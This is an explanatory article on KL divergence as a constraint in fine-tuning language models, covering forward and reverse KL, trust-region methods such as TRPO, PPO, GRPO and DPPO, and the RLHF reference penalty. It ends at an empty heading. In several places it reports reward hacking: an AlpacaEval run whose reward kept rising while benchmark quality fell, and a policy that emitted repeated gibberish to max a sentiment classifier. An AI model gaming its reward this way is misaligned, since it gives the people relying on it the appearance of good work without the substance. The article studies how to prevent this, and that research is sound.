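# Kullback-Leibler divergence as a constraint in fine-tuning language models

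## What KL divergence measures and where it enters fine-tuning

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it in statistics in 1951. Developers of language models now use it to limit how much a model changes during fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general text predictor into an assistant or a problem solver. Fine-tuning often pushes a model to raise a score. The score is usually imperfect, and a model that changes enough to maximise it can lose abilities it had before. Lambert's *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook on this kind of training, lists symptoms including repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in badly wrong answers. A KL constraint penalises such changes to the model, or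 forbids them beyond a set amount.

### A language model as a policy

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A sampler picks one, appends it and repeats, until it picks a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product of next-token probabilities, as the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, an appendix to the same textbook, sets out:

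π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y is a response of T tokens. π stands for "policy", a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. An action can be defined as a single token or the entire response. The model is the same either way, and KL divergence can compare two models at either level.

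A language model is usually trained in several stages. Pretraining fits it to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on prompts paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred response the higher score. The model being trained, called the policy, then generates its own responses, and an optimiser makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Comparisons are useful data because a rater can often say which answer is better without being able to write the ideal one (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards keeps the same loop but replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or a program passes its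 tests.

### The definition

For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is

D(P||Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ), with the sum running over all outcomes x.

The KL divergence D(P||Q) is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of the outcome's probability under P divided by its probability under Q. The unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base 2, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A divergence of one nat means that samples from P are typically e (about 2.7) times as probable under P as under Q. In the lecture *Q&A 2*, Lambert interprets D(P||Q) through coding theory as the average extra message length when data from P is encoded with a code built for Q.

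Individual terms of the sum can be negative, since P gives some outcomes less probability than Q does, but the total is never negative. The divergence is the negative of the average of ln(Q/P) under P. Because the logarithm is concave, this average cannot exceed the logarithm of the average of Q/P. The average of Q/P is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

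KL divergence has no upper limit. If P gives any probability to an outcome to which Q gives none, the ratio's denominator is zero and the divergence is infinite. Textbook definitions therefore require Q(a) to be above zero wherever P(a) is, as *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) states. Language models seldom break this condition, since they normally give every token some probability. But Zhao points out that the probability of a whole sequence can still be extremely small, and then the divergence is very large but finite. If a tuned policy always gives one fixed response that the original model would produce once in 10⁴⁰ attempts, its divergence from the original is ln(10⁴⁰), about 92 nats.

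### From tokens to responses

Nobody can carry out the sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are already 10⁵⁰ strings of ten tokens. What makes the quantity manageable is the chain rule. Write h_t for the prompt together with the tokens before position t, and π_ref for the model with which one compares the policy. Then

D(π||π_ref) = Σ_t E[ D( π(·|h_t) || π_ref(·|h_t) ) ], where E averages over histories h_t that π itself generates.

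The KL divergence of a response is the expected sum of its per-token KL divergences. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) contains a short proof. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the log-ratio between two models is also a sum. The term for position t depends only on the tokens up to t, so averaging over later tokens leaves it unchanged. With the earlier tokens fixed, the average of this term over token t is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) counts the end-of-sequence token as part of the vocabulary, so responses of different lengths need no separate treatment.

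KL divergence over a response is the sum of per-token terms, so it grows with length. At 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token response has a KL of 5 nats. A reported KL figure therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it is per token or per response.

KL divergence weights disagreements about the next token by how often the first distribution produces the preceding text. Suppose the tuned policy π opens its replies with "Sure" 90% of the time and the reference model π_ref does so 50% of the time. Any disagreement between the two about what follows "Sure" has weight 0.9 in D(π||π_ref) and 0.5 in D(π_ref||π). *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) concludes that choosing a direction for whole responses also fixes which model's text the average runs over. A loss written token by token can separate these two choices. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence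 gradient estimation for RL*, discuss one such mixture, in which per-token terms D(π_ref||π) are averaged over text from π. Its gradient is not that of any divergence between whole responses.

### What each direction penalises

When a policy π is being trained and the reference model π_ref stays fixed, D(π||π_ref) is the reverse KL and D(π_ref||π) is the forward KL. The two differ greatly on behaviour that is rare under one of the two models, which is also the behaviour of most interest in fine-tuning.

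Take some behaviour, say ending an answer with an invented citation, that the reference model shows in one response out of a million. After fine-tuning, the policy shows it in 1% of responses. Sort all responses into those with the behaviour and those without it, and the two directions give

reverse KL: 0.01 · ln(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 · ln(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats

forward KL: 0.000001 · ln(0.000001 / 0.01) + 0.999999 · ln(0.999999 / 0.99) ≈ 0.010 nats

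In both lines the ratio for the behaviour is ten thousand. The reverse KL weights that ratio by 1%, because the tuned policy now shows the behaviour that often. The forward KL weights it by one in a million, which makes its contribution negligible, so nearly all of the forward KL comes from the other responses becoming slightly rarer. If fine-tuning instead cuts a 1% behaviour to one in a million, the two KL values swap.

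| Share of responses with the behaviour | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| From one in a million to 1% | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| From 1% to one in a million | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| From zero to 1% | infinite | 0.010 |
| From 1% to zero | 0.010 | infinite |

Reverse KL therefore mainly penalises what the tuned policy adds, and forward KL what it deletes. The bottom row shows how small the penalty for deletion can be under reverse KL. A policy that drops a behaviour completely, and otherwise keeps the reference model's proportions, has a reverse KL of −ln(1 − p), where p is the behaviour's share of the reference model's output. Dropping half of everything the reference model does would give a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

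These figures are lower bounds on the KL divergence. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that sorting outcomes into groups never raises a KL divergence, and leaves it unchanged only if the probability ratio is constant within each group. The tuned policy in the example has a divergence of exactly 0.082 nats if it makes every response with an invented citation ten thousand times more likely and scales down the probabilities of all other responses by one common factor. The divergence is higher if the policy also changes its tone or the citation it uses most often.

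The same asymmetry governs how strongly a penalty pulls a policy back. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) derives the slope of each divergence with respect to a token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. With π_ref as the fixed distribution, the slope for token v is π(v) − π_ref(v) under forward KL and π(v) · [ln(π(v)/π_ref(v)) − D(π||π_ref)] under reverse KL. Suppose a token's probability has fallen from 1% under π_ref to one in a million under π. The forward slope is about −0.01 and the reverse slope about −0.000009, roughly a thousand times weaker. Because the reverse slope is multiplied by π(v), reverse KL barely pushes the policy to resume producing a token it has almost stopped producing.

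### Names and shorthand

By the usual convention, forward KL puts the fixed distribution first, and reverse KL puts the distribution being trained first. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) defines the terms this way. The same convention applies when a model learns to imitate a target, so D(target||model) is forward KL and D(model||target) is reverse KL.

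Not everyone follows the convention for "forward" and "reverse" KL. Tang and Munos use "reverse-KL" for the divergence with the reference model first. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) use penalties with the tuned policy first. They call these "forward" in the main text, but call one of them "reverse" in an appendix. The prepositions vary too. D(P||Q) is the divergence "from P to Q" in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* and the distance "from Q to P" in the RLHF Book. The reliable way to tell what a given penalty does is to check which distribution comes first in the formula.

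Lambert reports that post-training teams also use "KL distance" as shorthand for how much a model has changed, but concedes to a viewer that the term is wrong. KL divergence is not a metric because it is not symmetric and does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

### Total variation and Pinsker's inequality

A quantity that does behave like a distance is total variation:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

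It equals the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event, and it lies between 0 and 1. If two models have a total variation of 0.05, no behaviour of any kind can differ in frequency between them by more than five percentage points. That is the sort of statement one would like to make about a tuned model, and Pinsker's inequality obtains it from a KL divergence in nats:

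TV(P, Q) ≤ √( D(P||Q) / 2 )

Total variation is symmetric, so the bound holds for the KL divergence in either direction, and the smaller of the two values gives the tighter bound. *TMS* (2026) applies the inequality to a tuned model and its starting model. For evaluation scores between −1 and 1, it bounds the change in the average score by √(2D), so at a divergence of 0.02 nats the average can change by at most 0.2.

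How tight the bound is depends on the kind of change. For a behaviour that rises from 50% to 60% of responses, the reverse KL is 0.020 nats and Pinsker's bound is 0.100, almost exactly the true total variation of 0.1. For the behaviour that rises from one in a million to 1%, the true total variation is 0.01, but the bound is 0.20 from the reverse KL or 0.07 from the forward KL. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same pattern for next-token distributions, where the inequality is tight when the difference spreads evenly across the vocabulary and loose when a few tokens account for it. Total variation and reverse KL also rank the two changes in opposite orders, since the first change has ten times the total variation of the second but only a quarter of the reverse KL.

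Pinsker's upper bound on total variation reaches 1 when the KL divergence is 2 nats, and beyond that it excludes nothing. A 500-token response reaches 2 nats at an average of 0.004 nats per token, so for long responses the inequality is useful only for very small changes. It also gives no bound in the other direction, because two models can be almost indistinguishable in total variation and still have an infinite KL divergence if one gives a tiny probability to something the other rules out.

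### Three distributions to compare a policy with

Fine-tuning methods use KL divergence against three different things, and much confusion about "the KL term" comes from running them together.

The sampling policy is the recent version of the model that generated the responses in the current training batch. Those responses are reliable evidence about the model being trained only while it stays close to the sampling policy, so an algorithm may keep each update within a region around that policy, called a trust region. The usual trust-region constraint makes the sampling policy the first argument of the KL divergence, which is convenient because the divergence can then be estimated from the responses already in the batch.

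The reference model is a fixed earlier model, often the one produced by supervised fine-tuning, so the divergence measures the accumulated change since then. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard RLHF objective as the expected reward minus β · D(π||π_ref), where the coefficient β is the amount subtracted per nat of divergence. It justifies the penalty on the grounds that a policy would otherwise exploit errors in the reward model. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 penalise a KL divergence from a reference model.

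When the policy should come to resemble a target distribution, training drives the divergence between them towards zero. The target may be a stronger model, a set of demonstrations, or a distribution defined only by a formula. Supervised fine-tuning is one example, because its loss equals the forward KL from the distribution of the demonstrations to the policy, plus a constant.

The method of He and colleagues uses all three. It penalises divergence from both the sampling policy and the initial model, works out the optimal distribution under both penalties, and then fits the policy to that distribution by forward KL. They were responding to a conflict between the first two constraints. As training proceeds, the sampling policy moves away from the initial model, and the set of policies close to both shrinks. Limiting each update alone would not prevent this, because each limit is measured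 from the latest sampling policy, and several thousand small changes can add up to a large one.

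## Trust regions that limit each update

Generating text is slow, so reinforcement learning systems for language models typically sample a large batch of responses, split it into smaller batches and update the model after each one. After the first update, the policy being trained, π, differs from the policy that generated the responses, μ.

On average, importance weighting corrects for this exactly. It multiplies each response's reward by π(y|x)/μ(y|x), the factor by which the response has become more or less likely. This factor is a product over tokens, so it can become very large or very small for long responses. If π gives each of 500 tokens 2% more probability than μ did, the weight is 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000. With 2% less per token, it is about 0.00004. A few responses with large weights would then dominate the update. Trust-region methods instead correct each token separately, which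 introduces an error, and keep π close enough to μ for the error to stay small.

### The surrogate objective and its error

Let h_t again stand for the prompt and the tokens before position t. The advantage A(h_t, y_t) is the change in expected final reward when token y_t follows h_t and μ writes the rest. Along one response these changes add up to the response's reward minus the average reward that μ earns on the prompt, because all the intermediate expectations cancel. Averaging over responses from π gives the performance-difference identity, where J is a policy's expected reward:

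J(π) − J(μ) = E[ Σ_t A(h_t, y_t) ], with responses y drawn from π.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, build their method (TRPO) on a version of this identity for discounted rewards. The identity is exact, but it requires samples from every candidate π. Their surrogate objective needs only samples from μ:

L(π) = E[ Σ_t r_t · A(h_t, y_t) ], with y drawn from μ and r_t = π(y_t|h_t) / μ(y_t|h_t).

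The ratio r_t corrects for the choice of token t but not for the tokens before it, which still come from μ. At π = μ, the surrogate L has the same value and gradient as J, so a small enough step that raises L also raises J.

A toy example shows how the surrogate fails for larger steps. Suppose a response earns a reward of 1 if it contains a caveat in exactly one of two places, and μ inserts a caveat in each place independently 10% of the time. The expected reward is 0.18. If π raises both frequencies to 12%, the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.032 and the true gain is 0.031. If π raises both to 90%, the surrogate predicts a gain of 1.28, more than the highest possible reward, because it calculates the effect of each change as if the other had not happened. The true gain is zero, since 18% of responses still have exactly one caveat.

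The error therefore comes from responses in which the two policies differ at least twice, and it shrinks with the square of the difference between them. Schulman and colleagues turn this into a lower bound:

J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L(π) − C · max D(μ||π), with C = 4γ·A_max / (1 − γ)².

The maximum runs over all histories, A_max is the largest absolute advantage, and γ is a discount factor just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Both terms on the right are zero at π = μ, so a policy that maximises the right-hand side is never worse than μ. However, at γ = 0.99 the coefficient C is about 39,600 times A_max, and a penalty that large allows only tiny steps.

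### TRPO and the Fisher information matrix

TRPO makes two compromises to get larger steps. It replaces the penalty with a hard limit, and the maximum over histories with an average:

maximise L(π) subject to E[ D(μ(·|h)||π(·|h)) ] ≤ δ, with histories h drawn from μ.

In experiments with simulated swimming, hopping and walking robots, Schulman and colleagues set δ to 0.01 nats throughout, and TRPO learned every task. A similar method with a fixed penalty coefficient learned the easier tasks but never produced a hopping or walking gait that moved forward. The researchers could test a version that limits the maximum divergence only on a small pole-balancing problem, where it learned somewhat more slowly than TRPO.

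The original proof does not cover a limit on the average. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later supplied a worst-case guarantee for it, one that depends on δ. That paper writes the constraint as D(π||μ), the reverse of TRPO's. For steps this small the swap changes almost nothing, which a short expansion makes clear. Write the new probability of each token v as π(v) = μ(v)·(1 + u_v), so that u_v is its relative change. Then

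D(μ||π) = ½ Σ μ(v)·u_v² − ⅓ Σ μ(v)·u_v³ + …

D(π||μ) = ½ Σ μ(v)·u_v² − ⅙ Σ μ(v)·u_v³ + …

The leading terms are identical. If training changes the model's parameters by a small vector Δ, then u_v is approximately Δ·∇ln π(v), and the leading term becomes ½ ΔᵀFΔ. Here F, the Fisher information matrix, is the average of ∇ln π(v) ∇ln π(v)ᵀ over tokens and histories from μ. TRPO uses this quadratic form to choose the direction of its step.

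When a token's probability goes from 50% to 51%, both divergences are 0.00020 nats. The expansion requires small *relative* changes, and rare tokens are the first to break this condition. In the earlier example of invented citations, the relative change was about 10,000 and the two divergences differed by a factor of eight. Changes that large are more likely to build up between a tuned policy and its reference model over thousands of updates than to occur within one update. The direction of the KL penalty therefore matters little in a trust region, though it is a major choice in a reference penalty.

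### PPO and GRPO

TRPO has to solve a system of equations in F at every step. That was feasible for its networks of tens of thousands of parameters but is impractical for models with billions. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed two replacements that need only ordinary gradients.

The first puts the divergence back into the objective as a penalty, β·D(μ||π), and adapts β. After each policy update the algorithm measures the divergence. If it is less than the target divided by 1.5, β halves; if it is more than 1.5 times the target, β doubles. (This β multiplies a divergence from the sampling policy. The β of the reference penalty is a separate coefficient.)

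The second replacement, ratio clipping, is what people usually mean by PPO. It contains no divergence at all:

L_clip(π) = E[ Σ_t min( r_t·A_t, clip(r_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A_t ) ]

A_t is the estimated advantage, and the clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, commonly 0.8 and 1.2. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. If the ratio moves the wrong way, for example above 1.2 for a token with a negative advantage, the token still contributes to the gradient, which pushes the ratio back.

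Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82 on seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The best adaptive penalty averaged 0.74 and the best fixed penalty 0.72. These differences were much smaller than the effect of using neither clipping nor a penalty, which lowered the average to −0.39, largely because of one task that went very badly.

*KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) proves that the gradient of PPO's clipped objective equals that of a KL penalty whose coefficient varies from token to token. The coefficient is zero except where clipping is active, where it is −r_t·A_t and cancels the token's gradient. The algebra is correct, and training curves on five robotics tasks were indistinguishable. But when a clipped token has a positive advantage, the coefficient is negative, so the penalty term rewards a larger D(μ||π), and the identity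 does not bound the divergence. Clipping itself does not bound it either, because it removes only the clipped token's gradient, while updates for other tokens change the same parameters and can move that token's ratio further outside the clipping range.

PPO normally estimates advantages with a critic, a second network that predicts the expected reward of a partial response. Critics for language models are costly to train and often inaccurate. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, does without one. It samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and compares each with the group's average:

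A = R(y) − (1/G) Σ R(y_i)

If two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Every token in a response is assigned that response's advantage. If all eight are correct, the advantages are zero and the prompt provides no learning signal. The original version of GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, but some later implementations omit this step. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, so any fault in clipping also affects GRPO.

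### One token's ratio as a stand-in for the divergence

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, by Penghui Qi and colleagues, argues that clipping is poorly suited to language models. The total variation between μ and π at one position equals half the average of |r_t − 1| over tokens sampled from μ. PPO checks |r_t − 1| only for the sampled token, which gives a one-sample estimate of that average. The estimate is noisy when the vocabulary contains many tokens of tiny probability. The two cases below illustrate the problem, with KL computed by treating all tokens other than the sampled one as a single outcome.

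| Change in the token's probability | Ratio | Clipping at 0.8 and 1.2 | Probability moved | D(μ\|\|π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | stops a further rise | 0.0099 | 0.0095 nats |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | permits a further fall | 0.19 | 0.18 nats |

Clipping blocks the change with the smaller divergence and allows the one whose divergence is about nineteen times larger. Qi and colleagues found that the most frequently clipped tokens in a GRPO run on a 4-billion-parameter model included numerals, mathematical symbols and words that structure an argument, such as "Wait", "Thus" and "Since". A smaller model learned faster when they removed both the upper and lower limits for tokens with a sampling probability below 0.1, and this worked better than removing either limit alone. Removing only the upper limit helped little, while removing only the lower one gave a fast start followed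 by a collapse in the variety of outputs.

They also adapt the improvement bound, since language-model training normally uses no discounting and at γ = 1 the coefficient C is infinite. For responses of at most T tokens and rewards of absolute size at most R_max, they prove two bounds:

J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L′(π) − 2·R_max·T(T − 1)·(max TV)²

J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L′(π) − 4·R_max·E[ Σ_t TV_t ]

TV_t is the total variation between the two next-token distributions at position t, and the expectation runs over responses from μ. L′ = E[ R(y)·Σ_t (r_t − 1) ] is a surrogate that uses the reward of the whole response. Qi and colleagues recommend the second bound for long responses because it lacks the factor T². However, this bound can only limit how much harm an update can do. It cannot guarantee an improvement, because L′ is never more than 2·R_max times the expected sum of the TV_t, so the right-hand side is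 never positive. The first bound can guarantee an improvement, but only if the maximum total variation is below roughly 1/T, which is 0.00006 for their longest responses of 16,384 tokens. The thresholds they use are thousands of times larger, so the theory gives a reason to measure a divergence, but the thresholds must be justified by experiments.

Their method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), keeps the one-sided logic of clipping and changes the test. It drops a token's gradient if the ratio has already moved in the direction that the advantage favours and the divergence between the two next-token distributions exceeds a threshold. Storing full distributions over the vocabulary for every position would take too much memory, so DPPO uses one of two approximations:

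- The binary version distinguishes only the sampled token from everything else. Its total variation is simply |π(y_t|h_t) − μ(y_t|h_t)|.
- The top-k version tracks the k most probable tokens and the sampled one, and lumps the rest together.

The binary and top-k versions are both lower bounds on the true divergence. The binary version misses any shifts in probability among the other tokens. The top-k version misses little, since in one training run the top 20 tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps. Training results with the two versions were similar, which suggests that the shifts the binary version misses matter less than one might expect.

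The binary rule is equivalent to a clipping range that is wider for tokens less likely under μ, because |π − μ| ≤ δ is the same condition as |r_t − 1| ≤ δ/μ. At δ = 0.15, a token with probability 0.0001 can become about 1,500 times as likely, while one with probability 0.99 can fall only to 0.84. The change from 0.99 to 0.80 in the table would exceed both this limit and the KL threshold of 0.05. It would fall just within 0.2, the total-variation threshold used in most of the larger DPPO runs.

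### Two engines and stale samples

In practice, the ratio is not exactly 1 before the first update, contrary to the assumption so far. Most systems generate text with one program, the inference engine, and compute gradients with another, the training engine. Given identical parameters, the two produce slightly different probabilities because they round numbers and order their calculations differently. The relative differences are largest for low-probability tokens. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, found that tokens with a probability of 0.01 or less still made up 7.8% of those that one 30-billion-parameter model sampled. Mixture-of-experts models add another source of mismatch because they pass each token through a few of many subnetworks, and the two engines may pick different ones.

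Asynchronous training widens the gap between the policy that generated the data and the policy being trained. Responses differ greatly in length, and a system that waits for the longest leaves hardware idle. Asynchronous systems keep updating the model during generation, so a response may come from a policy several updates old. If the inference engine loads new parameters midway through a response, that response contains tokens from different policies. The trust region then has to account for the age of the data as well as the change made by the current update.

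Many open-source implementations deal with the mismatch by recomputing the probabilities of the sampled tokens in the training engine and measuring the ratio from those. The ratio then starts at 1 again, but the centre of the trust region moves away from the policy that generated the text. Qi and colleagues tested the consequences on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable algorithm should approach 100% accuracy in training. DPPO came close when its limit was measured from the inference engine's probabilities, but collapsed when it used recomputed ones. *Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that recomputing the probabilities at each gradient step lowered its own method's performance only slightly. The harm probably depends on how large the mismatch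 is and on what else limits changes to the policy.

In the same test, runs with no trust region collapsed even at a very low learning rate. To find the cause, the researchers added the weakest mask they could, which blocked an update only if the token had a negative advantage and its probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. This stabilized training, but a threshold of 0.8 was too loose to do so. At most 0.5% of updates reached the 0.5 threshold, so almost all of the instability came from a small fraction of updates that lowered the probability of tokens that were likely under the sampling policy.

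In larger runs on about 13,000 mathematics problems, with five configurations of 8- and 30-billion-parameter models, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and ended with better scores on the AIME competition problems of 2024 and 2025. GRPO collapsed in one configuration, and a method that keeps every token's gradient collapsed in another. For mixture-of-experts models, engineers often record which subnetworks the inference engine used and replay those selections in training. DPPO beat the other methods without using this replay, even though they did use it.

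Developers of large models also mask mismatched tokens directly. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, combines GRPO with a technique called IcePop. For each sample, IcePop compares the probabilities in the training and inference engines and suppresses the sample if their ratio is too far from 1. This ratio measures disagreement between the engines, whereas the ratio that PPO clips measures how far training has moved a token's probability. Z.ai also removed one source of disagreement by using a deterministic routine to select which earlier tokens the model attends to, so that both engines make the same selection.

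Masking a single token does not remove its effect on the tokens that follow. If the training engine gives one token in a response a very low probability, every later token follows a history that the trained policy would hardly ever produce, even if the later ratios are acceptable. *CARM* (2026) instead accepts or rejects whole responses, and a rejected response contributes nothing to the policy loss.

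### Smooth weights in place of masks

A mask is abrupt. A token just inside the threshold has its full gradient and a token just outside has none, with nothing to bring it back. Yao and colleagues propose Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization (DRPO), which multiplies each token's gradient by a continuous weight. Four of its authors also worked on DPPO, so this is a revision from within more than an outside critique. For a token that is moving away from its sampling probability the weight is

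w_t = 1 − |π(y_t|h_t) − μ(y_t|h_t)| / δ

The gradient falls to zero at DPPO's boundary and turns negative beyond it, which pulls the token back. When a token is already moving back, the minus sign becomes a plus and the gradient grows.

DRPO matched or exceeded the best accuracy of every alternative in six settings. Training without a trust region deteriorated in three of them, with accuracy falling from 0.25 to 0.17 in one case, but it remained stable in the other three, which weakens the claim that a trust region is always essential. DPPO's best threshold varied from 0.15 in one setting to 0.6 in another, and at 0.6 it performed about as well as DRPO. Part of DRPO's advantage is therefore that it needs less tuning.

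The explanation for the gains is less certain than the gains. Yao and colleagues attribute them to the corrective pull outside the boundary, but they report δ = 12.5 for their main runs. A probability cannot change by more than 1, so under the published formula the weight would always lie between 0.92 and 1.08 and could never reverse a gradient. Either the code scales δ differently from the formula, or something other than the corrective pull produced the improvement.

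They also tested the KL penalty that the PPO paper proposed as an alternative to clipping, and it did worse than DRPO in all six settings. The penalty used only the sampled token's log-ratio, so its gradient depends on r_t in the same way that clipping does. The result is evidence against that estimate of the divergence, but it gives little evidence about a penalty on the full next-token distributions.

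A similar doubt applies to Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 and K2.5 models, which, according to Yao and colleagues, use a penalty proportional to (ln r_t)². For small changes, half the average of this square equals the quadratic form that both directions of KL share, so the penalty is a sound measure near the sampling policy. Further away, it gives rare tokens too much weight. Half the squared log-ratio is 10.6 for the token whose probability rose from 0.0001 to 0.01, and 0.023 for the one whose probability fell from 0.99 to 0.80.

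DPPO also raised the reward faster than GRPO when a learned reward model scored the answers, but one of these runs shows a problem that no refinement of the trust region removes. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, a 4-billion-parameter model began with a length-adjusted win rate of 59.4%. After 150 steps, GRPO had raised it to 77.1% and DPPO to 80.9%. Between steps 150 and 450, DPPO's reward rose from 51 to 70 while its benchmark score fell. Qi and colleagues attributed this to reward hacking and reported the earlier checkpoint.

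## The penalty against a reference model

A reference penalty measures the policy's distance from a fixed model. A trust region moves with the policy, so it could not prevent the reward hacking in the AlpacaEval run. Researchers tried the reference penalty on models that generate music and molecules before applying it to large language models.

### From melodies to dialogue

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, took the idea from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises its reward minus a charge for departing from some default behaviour. Their default was a small network that had learned to predict the next note in 30,000 songs. They froze one copy as the reference model and trained another by reinforcement learning, with a reward built from rules of music theory such as staying in key. The objective was

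E[r(y)]/c − D(π||π_ref)

Multiplying this by c does not change which policy is best, so c plays the role of β.

The original network put 63% of its notes in excessively repeated runs, and the tuned networks put almost none there. A network trained on the rules alone stopped following the patterns in the songs. Its typical note had a probability of 0.026 under the reference model, about what each of the 38 possible actions would have if all were equally likely. The three networks trained to stay close to the reference model kept this probability higher through three million training steps, and listeners preferred their melodies to the original network's. One of the three just added ln π_ref to the reward, which is only part of a KL penalty, and listeners rated it as highly as the best version with the full penalty. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using a reference model than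 for using KL divergence in particular.

A second experiment, on strings that encode molecules, showed a limit of the method. The share of valid molecules rose from 30% to 36%, but a drug-likeness score fell from 0.68 to 0.42 because the tuned network tended to generate simple molecules with many carbon atoms. Carbon was already common under the reference model, so the penalty did little to discourage it.

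*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the same penalty to chatbots trained on recorded conversations. Without the penalty, a chatbot exploited its reward by asking implausible questions.

### The modified reward and its purposes

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the penalty to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Labelers picked the best of four continuations of a text, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and PPO trained the policy on two million continuations. For two tasks, continuing a passage of fiction in a happy or a vividly descriptive style, 5,000 comparisons were enough. Labelers preferred the tuned model to the untuned one 88% and 86% of the time. PPO maximised a modified reward:

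R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Averaged over the policy's own responses, the last term is the reference penalty, β · D(π||π_ref).

Ziegler and colleagues gave three purposes for the penalty, which can be split into −β·ln π(y|x) and +β·ln π_ref(y|x). The first part is larger for responses that the policy seldom gives, so it works as an entropy bonus that rewards varied output. The second part favours text that is likely under the reference model. This keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are still valid. It also keeps the text coherent and on topic, which was part of the goal in the style tasks, since the researchers asked labelers about style and relied on the penalty for the rest.

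A test without the penalty shows that the first part is not enough. The reward came from a classifier that estimates whether a product review is positive. With no penalty, the policy produced the same string of repeated words whatever the passage was about. With only an entropy bonus, the gibberish varied a little more, but "Love this ride instantly" kept appearing. Both policies averaged a score of about +8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive.

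### How the penalty is spread over tokens

The reward model scores only complete responses, while PPO can use a reward at every token. The log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the penalty divides naturally:

R_t = −β · ln( π(y_t|h_t) / π_ref(y_t|h_t) ), with r(x, y) added at the last token.

As *Back to Basics* (2024) points out, every token before the last therefore has only the KL part as its reward. Take a four-token reply about a hotel, with β = 0.1 and a reward-model score of 1.5:

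| Token | π | π_ref | Log-ratio | Token's reward | Sum from here to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.303 | −0.230 | 1.160 |
| wonderful | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.386 | −0.139 | 1.390 |
| stay | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.288 | +0.029 | 1.529 |
| (end) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.500 | 1.500 |

The policy makes this reply 30 times as likely as the reference model does, so the log-ratio is ln 30, or 3.40, and the modified reward is 1.5 − 0.34 = 1.16. The token "stay" adds a small bonus because the policy assigns it a lower probability than the reference model does.

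The last column shows why it is useful to spread the penalty across the tokens. PPO evaluates a token by the rewards from that token onward, so the penalty for "Truly" counts against "Truly" but not against "wonderful", which came later. If the whole penalty fell on the last token, the total would still be 1.16, but it would count equally against all four tokens.

A response that reaches the length limit has no end token, and reward models give unpredictable scores to truncated text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an earlier version of the RLHF Book, recommends scoring only finished responses and giving the others a fixed penalty. Ziegler and colleagues similarly assigned −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the right place.

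### What the distance buys

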